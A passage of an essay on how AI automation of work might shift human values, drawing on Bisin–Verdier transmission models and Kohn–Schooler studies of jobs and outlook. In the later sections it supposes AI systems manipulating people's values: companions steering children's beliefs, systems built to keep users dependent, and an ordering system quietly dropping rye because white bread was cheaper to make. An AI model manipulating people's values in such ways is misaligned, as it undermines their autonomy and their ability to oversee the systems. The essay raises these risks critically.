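Start with *V*₁ = 0.6 and *V*₂ = 0.2. The town settles with 75 per cent of people holding the work ethic, and both kinds of parent succeed directly 15 per cent of the time. Then AI takes over all the work. Part of what parents with the work ethic feared was that an idle child would end up poor, and now no child will. If this lowers *V*₁ to 0.2, their effort drops to 0.05 while the other parents' effort stays at 0.15 for the moment. The change in the first generation is

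0.75 × 0.25 × (0.05 − 0.15) = −0.019

or about 2 percentage points. The share with the work ethic falls to roughly 66 per cent after five generations and 60 per cent after ten, on its way to 50. At 25 years to a generation, the town would take about 250 years to get from 75 to 60 per cent. If parents stopped minding altogether, so that *V*₁ was zero, the work ethic would eventually die out.

This example uses invented numbers, but it suggests that a value can long outlast the conditions that made it useful. Models in which values spread only when they benefit the people who hold them would predict a faster decline. In Bisin and Verdier's model, a small group of parents who still believed in work could keep the belief alive if they tried hard enough to pass it on to their children.

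This depends on parents being able to pass on a value without help. In another version of the model, subtitled "It takes a village to raise a child", a parent's effort works only if the child also meets an outside adult who agrees. A craft tradition might work this way, since a child may not take what her mother says about good bread seriously until another adult agrees. This puts small minorities at a disadvantage. A value spreads to everyone if the share of people who hold it is above *V*₂ ÷ (*V*₁ + *V*₂), and disappears if the share is below that.

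With the original numbers the tipping point is 25 per cent, so the value survives in a town where 75 per cent hold it. If *V*₁ falls to 0.2, the tipping point rises to 50 per cent and the value still survives. If *V*₁ falls to 0.05, the tipping point rises to 80 per cent and the value is lost. In the first version of the model, the same fall would have left 20 per cent of the town holding it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which version describes a particular value, and nobody knows which one describes the values that people associate with work.

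### What jobs do to the people who hold them

In these models, people acquire their values in childhood and keep them. If that were true, losing a job at fifty couldn't change what someone cares about, and automation could affect values only through the next generation. The sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler spent decades studying whether jobs also change the adults who do them.

Kohn and Schooler began in 1964 with interviews of 3,101 employed American men. In 1974 they reinterviewed 687 of them and also interviewed many of their wives. The main difficulty was that independent-minded people may look for jobs that allow independence, so a correlation doesn't show that the job had any effect. Following the same people over time helps with this. Kohn and Schooler (1978) found in *The Reciprocal Effects of the Substantive Complexity of Work and Intellectual Flexibility* that both the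 complexity of the men's work and their intellectual flexibility were very stable over the ten years after allowing for measurement error, so any effect of work on the mind is probably slow.

*Occupational Self-Direction, Intellectual Functioning, and Self-Directed Orientation in Older Workers* (Schooler, Mulatu and Oates, 2004) is the longest follow-up. It covers 166 men and 78 women who had jobs in both 1974 and 1994–95, when they were aged between 41 and 83. Work counted as self-directed if it was complex, loosely supervised and not routine. To measure how self-directed people's outlook was, interviewers asked whether they agreed, for example, that obedience to parents is the most important thing to teach children, that anything is all right if you stay out of trouble, and that what happens to you is beyond your control. People who disagreed scored as more self-directed.

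Self-directed work and a self-directed outlook each increased the other, in both the younger and older halves of the sample. Schooler and colleagues also measured flexibility of thought, partly by asking people how they would choose a site for a hamburger stand and what they could say for and against cigarette adverts on television. In one version of the analysis, the effect of work on flexibility had a coefficient of 0.52, while the reverse effect was 0.09 and could have been due to chance. Another version showed effects in both directions. Fujihara, Kikkawa and Schooler (2018) report in *Work made us what we are* that the two-way relationships are the same for older men in the United States and Japan, so they probably aren't peculiar to American culture.

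There are good reasons to be cautious about cause and effect. Nobody assigned the jobs at random. To estimate effects in both directions at once, Schooler and colleagues assumed that the job someone held in 1974 had no separate effect on their outlook twenty years later, which is awkward for a theory about the lasting effects of work. They argue that their estimate of the later effect includes any earlier one, so the total is real even though its timing is unknown. The model was also complicated for a sample of 244 people, and they adjusted it after seeing how well it fitted the data.

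Of the 626 men who were working in 1974, only about a quarter were both working and available for interview two decades later. The researchers had more trouble finding Black participants and people with a fatalistic outlook than others, and 14 of the final 244 participants were African American.

For a post-AGI economy, the study's biggest limitation is that everyone in the sample had a job, so it can't compare working with not working. Still, if supervised, repetitive jobs make people more conformist, someone who leaves one might become more independent-minded, while someone who gives up a complicated job with plenty of freedom might become more conformist. We shouldn't expect the end of work to change everyone's values in the same way.

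If people stopped working, the effect on their values would depend a lot on what they did instead. Schooler's theory is that people develop initiative and independent judgement in environments that reward these qualities, and can lose them in environments that demand very little. A job is only one such environment. Schooler and Mulatu found in 2001 that demanding leisure activities improved older adults' intellectual functioning whether or not they were employed. Although the study concerned thinking rather than values, it suggests that running an amateur theatre could have some of the same effects as a good job. Those effects might be weaker if an AI system chose the play, directed it and settled casting disputes.

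This could also affect whether people keep control of work they don't do. One survey statement was that, in this complicated world, the only way to know what to do is to rely on leaders. If people without demanding work came to agree with that, they might be less likely to question the AI system that runs the bakery, even if they still had the legal right to shut it off. That is a guess based on attitudes to human leaders, and people might be more suspicious of machines.

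### Children among adults

AI systems might change people's values much more than the loss of work would. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to create and spread culture themselves. Jan Kulveit has compared people living among far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old among adults. The child has real preferences, but her parents can usually change them. They might use threats or tricks, though more often they only need to point out consequences she hadn't thought of or take her somewhere new. She knows much less than they do, so she can't easily tell good advice from bad. She also picks up beliefs without being argued into them, and probably believes in God if her parents are Christians.

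Bisin and Verdier's equation can give a rough sense of how large this influence could be. Return to the town where 75 per cent of people hold the work ethic and both kinds of parent succeed directly 15 per cent of the time. The other 85 per cent of children copy someone at random. Now let half of those children copy an AI companion instead, and let only 20 per cent of the companions favour the work ethic. The share who hold it then changes by

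0.85 × 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.75) = −0.23

in a single generation, or twelve times as much as it did when parents cared less. Parents would probably respond by trying harder, which would slow the change. But none of it would come from the loss of jobs.

The comparison with children isn't perfect. Adults have had decades to form their values, and the stability Kohn and Schooler found suggests they would be harder to influence than a five-year-old. But their position could be worse in other ways. Most parents love their children and want them to become independent, and the children do grow up. An AI system might work for a company that profits from keeping people dependent, and people might never match its abilities.

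Societies protect children from some kinds of influence but not others. An adult may coax a child into liking spinach, but in most rich countries grooming a child for sex is a crime. Kulveit thinks people living among advanced AI might need similar laws to shield their minds from certain kinds of interference, though he isn't sure such laws would work. If they were necessary, economists could no longer assume, as classical liberals do, that adults are the best judges of their own interests and should be free to make whatever deals they like. To illustrate the problem, he suggests imagining macroeconomics for a population aged ten and under.

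One reader replied that liberal societies already restrict things that hijack people's preferences, such as addictive drugs, and remain mostly liberal. They might only need more such protections, and could otherwise leave people free. That is possible if the dangerous kinds of influence are few and easy to recognise. But a ban on talking people out of their values, unlike a ban on heroin, would require someone to monitor conversations and decide which values were really theirs. If only AI systems could spot subtle manipulation by other AI systems, people would have to trust the ones that did the checking.

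### Old values or new ones

A change in values is hard to judge as good or bad when the people judging it have changed too. Automation left Ruth, the baker who wanted to find her own rye recipe, worse off by her old values but better off by those she held ten years later. Bisin and Verdier acknowledge that when preferences change, it is generally difficult to evaluate the situation without first adopting an ethical point of view.

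If we judge a change by the old values, nobody can make the result look better by changing people's minds. But nearly every change then looks bad. When the share of people with the work ethic falls from 75 to 60 per cent, those who hold it see 15 more people in every hundred living badly. Parents with imperfect empathy reason the same way. A farmer in 1800 might have done so too if his daughter wanted to leave the land and study the stars, but few of us would side with him.

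Judging by the new values has the opposite problem. If each person's life counts as good when it suits that person's own values, the town has lost nothing. By the same standard, it would have lost nothing if an AI system had persuaded everyone to want only what was cheapest to provide, and more thorough manipulation would make the result look better.

Sometimes a change can be judged without choosing between two sets of values, because it is better by both. Bisin and Verdier call a pattern of effort inefficient if another pattern would suit both kinds of parent better at every point in time. In the town where the share has settled at 75 per cent, the two sides' efforts cancel out. If all the parents stopped trying, the share would stay the same and everyone would be spared the effort. Both sides should welcome this, although each parent would be tempted to start again. But this criterion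 doesn't help with a change that is good by one set of values and bad by the other.

Stigler and Becker's approach would avoid the choice, because if tastes never really change, there is only one set of values to judge by. But it leads them to the uncomfortable conclusion that people who take heroin after accurately foreseeing the harm are better off than if someone stopped them. That argument depends on foresight, and a child born into a town without work never had the chance to foresee anything or to choose.

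Another response to this worry is that values have always changed with work, often for the better. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks today's values should last forever. If people learned from closely supervised jobs that obedience matters more than judgement, losing that lesson along with the jobs would be a gain. So would losing some of the preferences that Cholbi regards as adaptations to unjust conditions. But people in the past still had to feed themselves and run their towns, which limited how harmful their values could become. If machines did everything, people could hold almost any values without finding out that something was wrong.

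Looking at how people's values changed may be more useful. A woman who loses her taste for white bread after years of trying different loaves can learn the reason without minding it. But if a town's residents forgot about rye because the ordering system stopped listing it, and it did so because white bread was cheaper to make, they would have reason to be angry when they found out. A reasonable test of growth is whether people would still accept their new values after learning where they came from, but a clever enough manipulator could also make people approve of having been manipulated.

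A test that is harder to cheat is whether the same process could just as easily have produced the opposite value. Years of baking can change a baker's mind about many things, but they are unlikely to convince her that burnt loaves taste best, because she keeps tasting the bread. If an AI system could make a town love or hate rye depending on a setting, the town's love of rye would reflect that setting and give us no evidence about rye itself.

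Ordinary upbringing does badly on this test, since the Christian couple's child would probably have had a different religion with different parents. We don't usually call that manipulation, partly because the child will later meet people who disagree with her parents and can change her mind. Ruan's conditions for influence by AI systems, such as being able to refuse or leave, seem most important here. People who leave also need somewhere to go, which families with different values provide for each other today. Such alternatives would be much harder to find if most people got their outside opinions from the same few AI models.

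People's values can drift after work ends even if no one manipulates them. Ruth's grandchildren might lose interest in baking just because they had never done it. It is hard to call that growth, since they would be turning down something they knew only from stories. The town could keep a few ovens for anyone who wanted to learn. A grandchild who baked for a year and then gave it up would at least know what she was rejecting, though she still wouldn't know what it was like to bake for people who had no other bread.
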